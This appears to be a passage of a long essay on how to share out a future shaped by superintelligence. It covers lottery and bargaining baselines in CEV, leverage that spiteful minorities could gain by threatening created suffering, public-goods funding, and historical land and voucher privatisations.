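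Critch's result also leaves open how to set the starting weights. A machine that served only Alice would satisfy his condition, since any change that helped Bob would hurt her. Bob would not agree to it, so the parties also need a baseline, and Critch warns that each may exaggerate how well they could do alone. A random ballot removes part of this problem because the organisers set the odds, but people could still exaggerate how happy they would be with the lottery.

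## What could people who want to harm others do with a share or a chance?

Someone who sincerely wants other people to suffer can benefit from a random-dictator baseline without exaggerating. Cederborg (2023) makes this argument in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which criticises the version in which delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote.

He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves eternal torture. He assumes every delegate represents its person perfectly. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment a superintelligence could devise, unless the others offer them something they like better than a small chance of it. The others dread even that small chance, so they agree to vote for a lesser but certain punishment.

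The lesser punishment could still be horrific, since it only has to be much milder than the worst thing the AI can think of. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for what feels to them like 10¹⁵ years.

### How 1 per cent could take the whole future

Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note on Arbital in 2023 and gave a simpler version. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. The other 99 per cent rate that hell at −100, getting nothing at 0 and heaven at +1. If they all agree on what heaven is, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of them. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would give the 1 per cent all the resources in return for not building the hell.

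The table shows how the lottery's value to people outside the hostile group varies with the group's size and the severity of the hell.

| Hostile share of the population | Hell rated −1 | Hell rated −100 | Hell rated −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | −9.10 | −999.10 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.01 | −99.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.99 | −0.0001 |

The power of a group that wants to harm others depends on the probability of hell multiplied by its severity, so a group a hundred times smaller has about the same power if the AI can devise a hell a hundred times worse. A harmless group has far less power. If 1 per cent of people just wanted the resources for themselves, the lottery would be worth 99 per cent of the future to the others, who would give up at most 1 per cent of the future to avoid it.

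The fanatics would vote for the worst punishment even if nobody could offer them anything, because they want it. An AI that read their minds to check for bluffs would find that they were sincere. Refusing to pay can discourage a blackmailer, who usually threatens to do something he would rather not do, but it would not discourage the fanatics.

Yudkowsky's example shows the most that the hostile group could extract, and the actual deal might be less lopsided. Suppose a hundred people bargain over how to split the resources, and each side values resources in proportion to the amount it gets. One person is hostile and would like having all the resources as much as he would like the hell. If the others rate hell at −100, Nash's formula, with the lottery as the baseline, gives him 2 per cent, or twice an equal share. If they rate it at −10,000, the formula gives him everything.

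A lot therefore depends on whether there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for the people it threatens. If nobody could rate anything below −1 million, a single fanatic among 8.3 billion people would barely affect the lottery, though about 8,300 fanatics could still make it worse than nothing. One critic of Cederborg's argument also suspects that minds designed for happiness, unlike creatures shaped by evolution, could enjoy life about as intensely as they could suffer. If so, hell would be rated −1, and the 1 per cent could extract at most 2 per cent of the future.

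These reasons to doubt the size of the effect are a poor basis for running the risk, because nobody knows how bad a hell a superintelligence could devise. Yudkowsky called the problem more than sufficient reason to reject the baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice it, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Simply dropping the lottery wouldn't be safe either, because it would bring back the problem of the cruel 51 per cent majority described earlier.

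### Letting the winner choose only improvements

The AI safety researcher known online as davidad suggested letting the random dictator choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. The dictator could not choose hell, because it would leave its victims worse off than if the AI had never existed. This is close to the conditional random dictatorship described earlier.

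Cederborg answered that there might be no improvements to choose from. He imagines two zealots, Gregg and Jeff, who both want heretics to suffer but define heresy so differently that every person is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI makes Gregg's life better, Jeff thinks the world has got worse. Any change that helps anybody is likewise worse by the preferences of at least one of the two men, so two such people among billions would be enough to prevent the AI from doing anything.

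A critic replied that hostile people will usually accept a deal if they are given enough. In his example, ten people have one cake each and an AI can make 20 more. Nine of them just want cake, while the tenth also dislikes each cake the others receive as much as he likes one of his own. If the AI gives him 11 cakes and the others one each, he is two cakes better off by his own count (11 − 9) and everyone else is one cake better off. But his hostility gets him more than half of the new cakes. If everyone received two new cakes, he would consider himself 16 cakes worse off (2 − 18) and refuse.

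Cederborg then described a zealot, Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and that an AI that neglects this duty is unethical. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much it gave him. If the population includes Bob and one heretic who objects to being punished, no Pareto improvements remain.

The critic doubted that Bob would still think this way after extrapolation. Fanatics today tolerate heretics going unpunished and even trade with them. If Bob understood the universe better, "heresy" might no longer mean anything to him. Cederborg answered that Bob objects to an unethical AI being in charge, and no such AI is in charge today. Bob's attitude combines a belief in punishing the wicked, disgust at people who neglect their duties and a fear of the wrong side winning. These feelings are common,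 so Cederborg sees no reason to expect more knowledge to remove them from everybody. He also warned against designing the extrapolation to make Bob harmless, because that would mean rewriting his values.

There is some evidence that spite is common. The same critic cited figures showing that more than a fifth of people agreed they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. But those who agreed did not have to take the punch, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would choose with the future at stake.

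The critic also proposed counting an outcome as an improvement if it is better than what happens when the AI does nothing, since the AI already exists by the time anyone considers what it should do. Bob would then have less to object to, because an AI he considers unethical would exist either way. Cederborg replied with a different version of Bob, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This Bob still prefers the idle AI to one that acts without punishing heretics.

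A deadlock can arise without hostility. Cederborg gives the example of two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who disagree about a pile of stones from two ruined temples. One believes the AI must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and the other believes it must use them to rebuild the newer one. If neither will accept an AI that fails in the duty they believe it has, there is again no Pareto improvement.

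Cederborg is probably right that a strict limit would block everything, because it gives each of 8.3 billion people an absolute veto, and one stubborn person could block any plan. A plan could pass only if extrapolation made every such person relent. Doing nothing is still far better than creating a hell, but it leaves the future to whoever builds the next AI. How well the limit protects people also depends on which world it uses for comparison. If everyone expected to die without a superintelligence, a life barely better than death would count as an improvement.

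The organisers could break the deadlock by ignoring some people's objections, but those people would then lose their protection. Suppose only Bob and an altruist called Dave have to agree. Dave wants the average life to be as good as possible, and Bob considers half of humanity heretics. They might agree to give that half terrible lives and the other half wonderful ones.

### What could people do inside their own shares?

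Dividing resources looks safer because a share gives its owner no power over anyone else's, but hostile owners could still fill their own shares with minds created to suffer. If 1 per cent of people were hostile, everyone else could live undisturbed, but the hostile people's 1 per cent of the resources would include about 200 million galaxies.

For someone who cares about those minds as much as about any others, this could be as bad as the lottery. If hostile owners use their 1 per cent of resources to do a hundred times as much harm as the same resources would otherwise do good, the total is again 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. But a division would make this result certain, while the lottery would produce heaven 99 times out of 100. Hostile owners could also demand payment for not creating such minds, and altruists would have good reason to pay. A division would therefore need rules about created minds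 as well as rules against attacking other people.

The ELYSIUM proposal bans unwanted torture and using utopias as weapons, and it requires created minds to consent enthusiastically to being created. In an October 2024 discussion with Roko, Cederborg described a way around all three rules.

Suppose the AI advocate that builds Bob's utopia wants to punish a living heretic called Steve. It designs OldSteve, a mind that Steve could have become in other circumstances and that Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone torturing him. The advocate can create many copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a long time, which Steve would find horrifying.

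Roko replied that this would be a problem only if the advocates were far more powerful than the AIs enforcing the rules. But Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, and OldSteve's creation breaks no rule. An advocate cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could find gaps that no human would notice, so banning this trick wouldn't be enough. Roko suggested that AIs could help people negotiate better rules. But those negotiations would also need a baseline, and a bad one would give hostile people leverage over the rules.

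Convincing illusions might satisfy owners who only want to watch heretics burn, but they wouldn't satisfy Bob, who wants heretics to actually suffer.

Roko also suggested letting anyone block a computation in another utopia by surrendering as many resources as it used. The system would destroy both the surrendered resources and the computation's, so both sides would have strong reasons to negotiate. People who found something in another utopia intolerable could also stop it without trying to destroy the whole scheme.

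Cederborg objected that ten people could use this system to kill nine others. If everyone has an equal share, the ten can give up nine of their shares to destroy the nine that keep their victims alive, and still have one share between them. On the earlier figures, each of the ten would still have about 24 billion stars, so the abundance that makes it easy to be generous also makes it easy to be spiteful. In the same way, a 55 per cent majority could destroy everything the other 45 per cent owned and keep a tenth of all resources.

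Roko thought that the scheme could ban threats, much as countries ban protection rackets, and that a majority this hostile would probably stop anyone from building ELYSIUM. A ban on threats works against people who want something in return, but does little against those who would be happy to destroy their neighbours anyway. Cederborg pointed out that the majority would be millions of uncoordinated people, who may not try to block a scheme just because their AI advocates could later find ways to exploit it for them. The simplest solution would be to forbid destroying another person's share, but people would then need some other way to stop a cruel utopia.

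Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would let people hide themselves from other utopias, except for checks on things such as torture. An advocate that didn't know Steve existed could hardly set out to hurt him. But if Bob had known Steve before the division, the AI would have to delete Bob's memories of him, including those of mutual friends talking about him. Deleting so much could distort the values that the advocate was supposed to extrapolate. Steve would also have influenced other people in ways that a clever AI could use to find him. Even a perfect block wouldn't protect new minds. Roko conceded that Bob's advocate might create and mistreat someone who resembled Steve, and the block would keep Steve from finding out.

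The hardest part is deciding what created minds can consent to. Roko cited Scott Alexander's proposal that, in a world of separate communities, every child should learn about the other communities from an outside teacher and be able to ask to leave. OldSteve could have the same rights, but his maker could have designed him to stay. Roko also suggested testing what proportion of a mind's existence is miserable. This looks more promising because it would detect OldSteve's suffering whatever caused it. However, enforcers would have to inspect every private world and measure misery in minds unlike any that exist today. They might also forbid hard lives that people would gladly choose.

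### What would each remedy give up?

One proposal keeps bargaining but removes hostility from the baseline. In the first round, people bargain with modified preferences, which keep what each person wants to experience but treat everyone else's experiences as already exactly what that person would like. Bob has no reason to bargain for Steve's punishment, because his modified preferences treat Steve as already suffering. The result of this round becomes the baseline for a second one, in which everyone's real preferences count. Bob can now ask for Steve to suffer, but Steve can refuse and keep what he has.

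The drawback is that the first round excludes kind wishes for others as well as cruel ones, so altruists start the second round from a baseline that ignores what they wanted for others. Only people alive at the launch take part, so created minds have to rely on altruists to bargain for them. The method also has trouble with anyone who wants to experience another person's suffering from the inside, because an AI might be unable to create that experience without creating something very like the victim.

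Cederborg would change which preferences the AI considers. The AI would ignore any preference about Steve unless it shows concern for his wellbeing or he approves of the AI considering it, and the same rule would protect everyone else. Once nobody can threaten the heretics with the worst punishment, they have no reason to vote for the lesser one. In his later exchange with Roko, Cederborg added that everyone can have this protection without contradiction, because it concerns which preferences an AI adopts and doesn't promise anyone a particular outcome.

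This would also exclude some reasonable wishes. A woman who wanted her attacker punished would need his approval. Much would also depend on what "about" and "concern" mean. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that burning a heretic will save the heretic's soul, and Bob could say that his wish is about having an ethical AI, not about Steve. A mind that doesn't exist yet can't approve or refuse anything. Cederborg considers this kind of protection necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

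Excluding hostile people would be more direct. Arbital discusses what to do if 90 per cent of people would happily own artificial slaves, even after everyone's wishes were extrapolated. If the people who helped build the AI rejected the result, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the builders rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down safely. The argument for this exclusion is that people who think it acceptable to act without concern for others can't consistently object when others exclude them.

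Excluding people who fail a test would sacrifice the equal standing that makes both CEV and the random ballot attractive, and whoever designed the test would be tempted to make their rivals fail it. One critic of Cederborg thinks excluding fanatics would be unlikely to start a fight over AI because they are so unpopular. That seems plausible for the few people who want others tortured forever, but excluding 90 per cent of humanity could easily start a fight.

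The remaining option is to fix certain rights before any division or draw. No share or winning ballot would then allow its owner to torture anyone or to create a mind that suffers beyond a set limit. The rights would protect created minds from the start, so nobody would have to bargain on their behalf. If the rights reliably ruled out every hell, the 1 per cent in Yudkowsky's example would have no more leverage than a harmless group of the same size.

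But somebody would have to impose these rights without everyone's consent, since Bob would veto them. If people voted or bargained over them instead, a large bloc might demand an exception. For example, a rule against simulating living people might exclude one man whom millions wanted to punish. A mistake in the rights could also last a very long time, which is a reason to keep the list short. A ban on extreme suffering would override far fewer people's wishes than a complete moral code, but would still rule out the outcomes that give hostile people most of their power.

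## What about goods and rules that everyone has to share?

A ban on extreme suffering protects created minds only if it applies in every share, so owners can't each have their own version. Other things would also stay common after people divided the rest. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who haven't paid, as with street lighting.

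### What would people still have to share?

Owners could provide some protection against catastrophe separately. Each could defend her own planets against asteroids at her own expense. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. If an experiment in one share could start it, a ban would have to cover every share to protect anyone.

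Each share can have its own internal rules, but neighbours need common rules about who owns what and what counts as an attack.

Much of the Earth can be divided. A city and a forest can occupy different valleys, two religions can use the same hill on different days, and one budget can pay for several restoration projects. But everyone breathes the same air, and nobody can take the planet apart for raw materials without affecting everyone else.

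Colonies could have enforcers of different designs, as described earlier. But somebody has to switch on the first system before any colonies exist, and that system will influence everything that comes later.

People also have wishes about the universe as a whole. If Ann's wish is about the amount of something, such as having many happy lives, she can use her own share to further it, and every extra unit of resources helps. But if her wish is about what happens everywhere, such as no animal suffering on a farm, a single farm in Ben's share where animals suffer defeats it.

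| What people share | What they can divide | What needs one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against catastrophe | local defences, costs | which experiments nobody may run |
| Rules that secure the shares | rules inside each share | ownership, attacks, basic rights |
| The Earth | land, seasons, restoration budgets | air and climate, whether the planet survives |
| The enforcing AI | designs for later colonies | the first system |
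| Wishes about the universe | how much of something exists | whether something may exist at all |

### Why might nobody pay?

Suppose ten people have 10 units each. A unit spent privately is worth 1 to its owner. A unit spent on a common good, such as a defence system, is worth 0.3 to each of the ten, or 3 in total. Anyone who contributes a unit therefore gives up 1 and gets back 0.3.

| Who gives all 10 units | Value to each payer | Value to everyone else |
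|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10 |
| One person | 3 | 13 |
| Four people | 12 | 22 |
| Nine people | 27 | 37 |
| Everyone | 30 | – |

In every row, a payer would gain 7 by keeping her units. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays and each person ends up with 10 instead of 30, which is known as the free-rider problem. Even a group of four could do better by paying together than if nobody paid, but each member would do better still if she left the other three to pay.

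A random ballot wouldn't help here. The winner could spend all 100 units on the common good, which would be worth 30 to him, or keep them, which would be worth 100. A vote would help, because all ten people would support a rule that made everyone contribute.

Real people are more generous than the table suggests. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (2018) reports that research supports only a weak version of the free-rider hypothesis, in which groups pay less for public goods than would be best for them but rarely pay close to nothing.

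### Moral public goods

Forethought's essay is about goods that many people want for moral reasons, even though they may never benefit personally, such as the relief of distant poverty or the end of factory farming. Such goods could matter a great deal if people own galaxies they will never visit, since their reasons for preferring one use of a distant galaxy over another will be mostly moral or ideological.

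Milton Friedman described the idea before the term "moral public goods" existed, writing in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Every noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but none finds it worthwhile to give alone. Christiano concludes that taxation can leave even the people who pay most of the tax better off by their own standards.

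Forethought applies this to a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, or with something that everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about anybody else's. If they decide separately, they all choose simulations. If they all choose the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, so by her own standards she is a thousand times better off.

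A second model adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

where x is what she spends on basic goods, y is what she spends on simulations of herself, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | none |
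| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | none |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | none | $99 trillion |

In the second row, each person has $10,000. She spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations, because beyond $400 another dollar of simulations is worth more to her than another dollar of basics. In the third row, whenever she gives a dollar, everyone else gives one too. Together these gifts make $10 billion, which adds 0.05 to her utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. She therefore keeps $100 for basics and gives away the rest, and her utility rises from 260 to 505.

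So an equal division might leave the shared good unfunded even though everyone values it. A random ballot would do no better, because its winner would be in the same position as the single owner. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. In this model, the deal is worthwhile only if at least five billion people take part. Forethought thinks people may well value their private projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, in which case far fewer people would be enough.

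### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model assumes that twice as many simulations are always twice as good. Forethought calls such preferences plausible, because very rich people will have satisfied all their other wishes, but is very unsure what people will want in the long run. It also checked cases in which private spending becomes less valuable as people spend more. Working together never reduced spending on the shared good, but spreading resources widely sometimes did.

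In the ten-person example, suppose each person values her first 5 private units at 1 each and any more at nothing, while each unit of the common good is worth 0.05 to each person. If the resources are divided, each person keeps 5 of her 10 units and spends the other 5 on the common good, which receives 50 units in total. If a random ballot gives one person all 100 units, she keeps 5 and spends 95 on the common good. The common good receives more under the ballot, but each person's expected value is lower, at 5.25 instead of 7.5.

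Other people may give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good the money does, so a deal that makes every dollar go further wouldn't change how much they give. There is some evidence for this: people who learn that certain charities are extremely effective rarely start giving a much larger share of their income. Great wealth doesn't seem to make people proportionally more generous either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires' philanthropy amounts to about 6 per cent of what they would earn from a 5 per cent return on their wealth.

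People might also agree to fund something narrower than what everybody values. Suppose a nationalist values a unit spent on copies of himself at 1, a unit spent on his nation at 0.01, and a unit spent on a universal good at 0.0001. If a billion compatriots agree to match what he gives to the nation, each unit he gives is worth 10 million to him. A similar deal among all ten billion people to fund the universal good would be worth 1 million, so he prefers the national one. Christiano describes a similar problem between governments. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each government acting alone might send 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to 50 per cent.

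Shared goals can also be bad. Forethought gives the example of people who agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than spending the money on themselves. It expects such cases to be outweighed, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

### Can people escape the free-rider problem without taxes?

The obvious voluntary solution is an assurance contract, a conditional pledge to pay. If the ten people's contract requires all ten signatures, each gets 30 by signing and 10 by refusing, but one stubborn person can block the contract for everyone. If nine signatures are enough, the person who doesn't sign gets 37 while the nine who do get 27, so everyone would rather be the one who doesn't sign.

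Forethought calculated how often such contracts would succeed if they required 90 per cent of people to sign and everyone decided at the same time. With a thousand people who value the shared good at 1 per cent of private spending, the chance of success is about one in three. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. If they value it at only 0.001 per cent, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would receive $900 of benefit for $1.

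Some assurance contracts pay signatories a small reward if the contract fails. This makes signing a little more attractive, but the main temptation not to sign is still the hope that the contract will succeed without you. Another method, quadratic funding, tops up small gifts from many people. Under the usual formula, a project that receives ten gifts of one unit ends up with 100 units in total, so somebody else has to supply the other 90.

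A superintelligence could remove some obstacles, because it could predict exactly which deals people would accept and then enforce those deals. But if people expected this, they could change themselves so that they no longer cared about the shared good. Nobody would then ask them to contribute, and they would still benefit by the standards of their old values. The designer could promise in advance to include in the deal everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might change themselves before the promise was made.

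Forethought is also pessimistic about social pressure, which works best in communities of hundreds or thousands and can enforce arbitrary norms as easily as useful ones. It is more hopeful about "evidential cooperation in large worlds", which relies on the possible existence of huge numbers of similar decision-makers too far away to contact. If you fund a shared good, that is evidence that people who reason like you are doing the same. Free-riding then loses its appeal, because keeping your money is evidence that they are keeping theirs. Even a world dictator would have this reason to contribute. But this reasoning would persuade only people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice and believe their decisions are closely correlated with those of strangers in other parts of the universe.

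Forethought currently considers taxation the best approach, even though it makes some people pay for things they don't value. Suppose three of the ten people get nothing from the common good. If only the other seven pay, each of them gets 21 and the three keep 10 each. If all ten pay, the seven get 30 each and the three get nothing. Exempting the three would be fairer, but the organisers can't identify them just by asking, because anyone could claim an exemption.

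Forethought has spent less time on arrangements with several rounds, some of which look promising. *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2023) finds, in a mathematical model, that self-interested people can all contribute in full if a fundraiser approaches them in groups, one after another, and tells each group whether the previous one met its target. Each member knows that her group will miss its target without her, and each group expects its success to encourage later ones. The result depends on no group knowing that it is last, and the order might be difficult to keep secret if every participant had a superintelligent adviser.

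### Would billions of private utopias waste the universe?

Some people think the biggest problem with dividing resources is how little good the owners would do with them. Suppose the best use of a galaxy would create a trillion units of wellbeing, and an almost worthless use would create one. A pleasant private utopia might create a million. Someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible would regard the utopia as a nearly total loss, even though it is a million times better than the almost worthless use, because it creates only a millionth of what the galaxy could have produced.

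The simplest reply is that most people don't judge a future by its wellbeing per unit of resources. They want good lives for themselves and the people they love, and a system that converted them into more efficient minds would be a disaster by their standards. If they later came to agree with the utilitarians, they could use their own shares accordingly. But they may never seriously consider whether the utilitarians are right. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that most people would probably reject a wiser version of themselves's advice if they disliked it, and people might use their AI advisers mainly to compete for status.

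Utilitarians could also buy distant resources from people who prefer something closer to home, or find uses that satisfy both sides. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create people who are both blissful and wise. Such deals work best when one side is easy to satisfy. If most people would be content with a utopia in the Milky Way, utilitarians could have the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

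Trade achieves much less between people who both want as much as possible of different things. If two owners found a use of their galaxies that was nearly ideal for both, each would only double what they had. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred owners with different values would need one use that was nearly ideal for all of them. Similar values can even reduce the gains from trade. Two people who want to fill their galaxies with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

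Paying for a moral public good avoids this limit, because the benefit grows with the number of people who take part. The best answer to the waste objection is therefore to divide resources equally and have some way to raise money for shared projects. This would not satisfy a utilitarian whose idea of wellbeing hardly anyone else shared.

### How could people run a common budget?

The organisers could put resources into a common budget before distributing shares, so that nobody had to give up anything they already owned. Suppose there are ten people, each due 10 units. If the organisers held back 2 units per person and spent those 20 on the common good, each person would keep 8 units and get 6 units' worth of value from the common good, for a total of 14 instead of 10. People would still have to decide how large the budget should be and what to spend it on. *Coordinating Charitable Donations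 with Leontief Preferences* (2023) explains that getting people to contribute is a different problem from dividing the money among several public goods.

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) starts from the principle that each person owns an equal share of the decision, which leads to a mixture of projects instead of a single winner. The paper assumes that each person simply likes or dislikes each project.

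Suppose the ten people have a budget of 20 units. Six like a telescope and a seed bank, three like a museum and the same seed bank, and one likes only a monument.

| Rule | Seed bank | Monument |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to the project with most support | 20 | none |
| Each person steers an equal part | 18 | 2 |
| Help whoever is worst off | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise the product of everyone's satisfaction | 18 | 2 |

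Under the second rule, each person's 2 units go to the most popular project that she likes. This resembles a random ballot without the draw, except that it coordinates people's choices. The telescope and museum supporters all fund the seed bank, and the monument supporter still controls his tenth. The rule is strategy-proof and gives like-minded groups influence in proportion to their size. It sometimes wastes resources, though, because no method can be efficient and strategy-proof while guaranteeing everyone their equal share.

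The third rule treats nine people who agree as though they were one. Aziz and colleagues show that people have no reason to lie under it if the organisers can exclude them from whatever they claimed to dislike. That can work for club meetings or cable television, but nobody can exclude one person from the benefits of saving the planet. The fourth rule applies the Nash Lottery's formula to a budget. It is efficient and protects groups best, but people can gain by lying.

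Steering equal parts separately can also fail when people like projects to different degrees. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) gives an example in which half the voters value one project at 0.6, the other half value another at 0.6, and everyone values a third at 0.4. If each voter pays for their favourite, each favourite gets half the budget and everyone gets a value of 0.3. They would all get 0.4 if they spent the whole budget on the third project.

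Fain and colleagues therefore use a standard called the core. A spending plan is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the budget, such as 30 per cent of the money for 30 per cent of the people, and make all its members better off. A plan that gives everything to a 51 per cent majority is not in the core, because the other 49 per cent could do better with their own share. The plan that splits the budget between the two favourites also fails, because another plan would make every voter better off.

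One way to find a plan in the core is to imagine giving everyone an equal budget and personal prices, then adjusting the prices until everyone would choose the same plan. Economists call the result a Lindahl equilibrium. In the seed bank example, each person has 2 units to spend. The nine seed bank supporters each pay a ninth of the seed bank's price, so each can afford 18 units of it. The monument supporter pays the full price for 2 units of the monument.

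Fain and colleagues tested their methods on votes from real local budgets and found that simple approval voting had already produced fair results. But people choosing projects for a city probably disagree much less than people choosing the future of the universe. People can also still gain by lying, as the wilderness supporter did by falsely rating the park at zero. Someone who likes a monument best but also wants the seed bank can hide the second wish and leave the others to provide the seed bank. People gain less from such lies in large populations, unless nearly everyone else is indifferent and a few people decide the outcome.

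The same formula could help attract voluntary gifts. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) argues that people have a reason to join a common pool if it spends a like-minded group's money on projects that group approves. The formula does this, and may direct other people's money to those projects too. But if people care only about the total that reaches projects they like, a project that everyone approves can receive the whole budget. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* points out that donors may not have intended their other charities to get nothing, and instead considers donors who want their money spread evenly over the causes they like equally.

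Donors can also make their gifts conditional. Ann might offer to match whatever others give to the seed bank, or to give 5 units only if the total reaches 50. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) describes a scheme in which people can add and withdraw contributions during a fixed period, so nobody has to risk being the only one who pays. Conditional gifts make it easier for willing people to act together, but they don't stop others from benefiting without paying.

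### What still needs a vote, a veto or a draw?

A common budget doesn't settle questions that need a single answer, and no one decision rule suits all of them.

Vetoes work well against dangerous acts that one owner would impose on everyone else. If an experiment might destroy the universe, requiring every owner's consent would protect billions of people and block only one experiment. But vetoes would be disastrous for building defences, since one owner could stop a shield that all the others wanted. Votes suit defences and the taxes that pay for them, because doing nothing also has permanent results.

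A draw is a poor way to decide whether to do something irreversible. Suppose 99 per cent of people want to keep the Earth and 1 per cent want to take it apart. A random ballot would give everyone a 1 per cent chance of losing it forever. Repeated draws made results more even in the earlier examples, but here they would make things worse, because the Earth would have to survive every one. If the organisers held a draw every year, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

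Repeated majority votes have a milder version of the same problem, since a majority in one bad year could be enough to choose the irreversible option. The organisers could require a much larger majority for that option, or two votes many years apart. Aziz and colleagues likewise consider a single definite outcome best for rare, high-stakes decisions, and a lottery second best.

People may not be able to put off choosing the first enforcer indefinitely, and whatever they choose may be permanent. A draw would be easier to justify if they first excluded any design that failed strict safety tests or lacked very broad support. The losers would then have to live with a design they found acceptable but didn't like best. Without that step, if one person in a thousand favoured a design with a fatal flaw, the draw would give everyone a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

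Wishes about what happens everywhere are the hardest to settle. If a tenth of people wanted to forbid a harmless private practice, a random ballot would give them a 10 per cent chance of banning it throughout the universe. Majority rule would protect the practice only while its opponents were a minority, and *Convergence and Compromise* warns that majorities could ban things that matter greatly to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else. It seems better to let owners decide what happens inside their own shares and let others pay them to stop practices they object to. This doesn't work when people disagree about whether a practice has a victim, as with farming animals, because one side thinks the owner has no right to continue and so shouldn't have to be paid to stop.

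Abundance makes some of these conflicts easier to resolve. The people who want to take the Earth apart could have a thousand lifeless planets instead, and anyone who only wanted the raw materials would gladly accept.

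## What has happened where shares and lotteries were used?

Governments have several times split common property among individuals or drawn lots for it. The property was farmland, factories and oil money, all far smaller in scale than a galaxy, but the new owners faced some of the same pressures that owners of galaxies would.

### Shares in land, industry and oil

In 1887 the US Congress passed the General Allotment Act, usually called the Dawes Act, to break up reservations that Native American tribes held in common. Each head of household was at first to receive 160 acres and each minor 40, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a page from the US disaster agency FEMA. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* describes how the government declared the rest of the reservation surplus and offered it for sale. Native Americans held 138 million acres when the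 policy began. When it ended in 1934, they held 48 million acres according to FEMA, or 52 million according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

EBSCO reports that 60 million of the lost acres were land that the government had declared excess and disposed of itself. About two thirds of the loss therefore never belonged to individual owners, so it can't be blamed on owners who sold too early. Congress decided how much land a farming family ought to need and treated the rest as available. The founders of a future scheme could similarly argue that a tiny fraction of the universe would satisfy most people, give everyone a comfortable plot, and keep the remaining galaxies for themselves as surplus.

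The government was to hold each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it. But Project 1492 explains that in 1906 Congress let the secretary of the interior declare an owner competent and hand over full title sooner, which also made the land taxable. Many owners came from tribes that had never farmed, and many plots were too small or too poor to support a family. White buyers pressed owners to lease or sell, sometimes through intimidation or fraud. A waiting period like the one suggested for claims in space would therefore need to bind officials as well as owners. It would also work badly if people couldn't support themselves from their shares during the wait.

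Inheritance caused further trouble. *Dawes General Allotment Act*, an encyclopedia article, notes that heirs often ended up with scattered and fragmented holdings. If every owner leaves equal fractions to four heirs, a 160-acre plot has 64 co-owners after three generations and 1,024 after five. When the US General Accounting Office audited 12 reservations, it found about 80,000 owners and more than a million ownership records. Many of the interests would have covered less than one square foot if the land had been physically divided. Drexler wanted each family to provide for its descendants from its own portion of space. A galaxy is large enough to divide for a very long time, but heirs who owned it jointly would again have to decide collectively how to use it.

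Many tribes had also opposed the division of their land. The government, which aimed to dissolve tribal ownership and leadership, pressed them to accept it and eventually allotted 118 of 213 reservations. Individual shares work against people who want to hold their property together. A scheme for the future could let such groups take their shares as one block from the start, but it would then need a rule for members who wanted to leave with their part.

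Russia's voucher scheme, described earlier, ran from 1992 to 1994 and covered much of the state's industry. About 148 million people were eligible for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could sell it, exchange it for shares in a company or put it into an investment fund, but some of the funds collapsed or disappeared. The rules favoured people who already worked in the companies. Under the most popular option, managers and workers could buy 51 per cent of their own firm cheaply, and by the end of the programme these insiders owned about two thirds of the average privatised company. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who took part in the reform, calculated that, at the prices paid in vouchers, the whole of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen.

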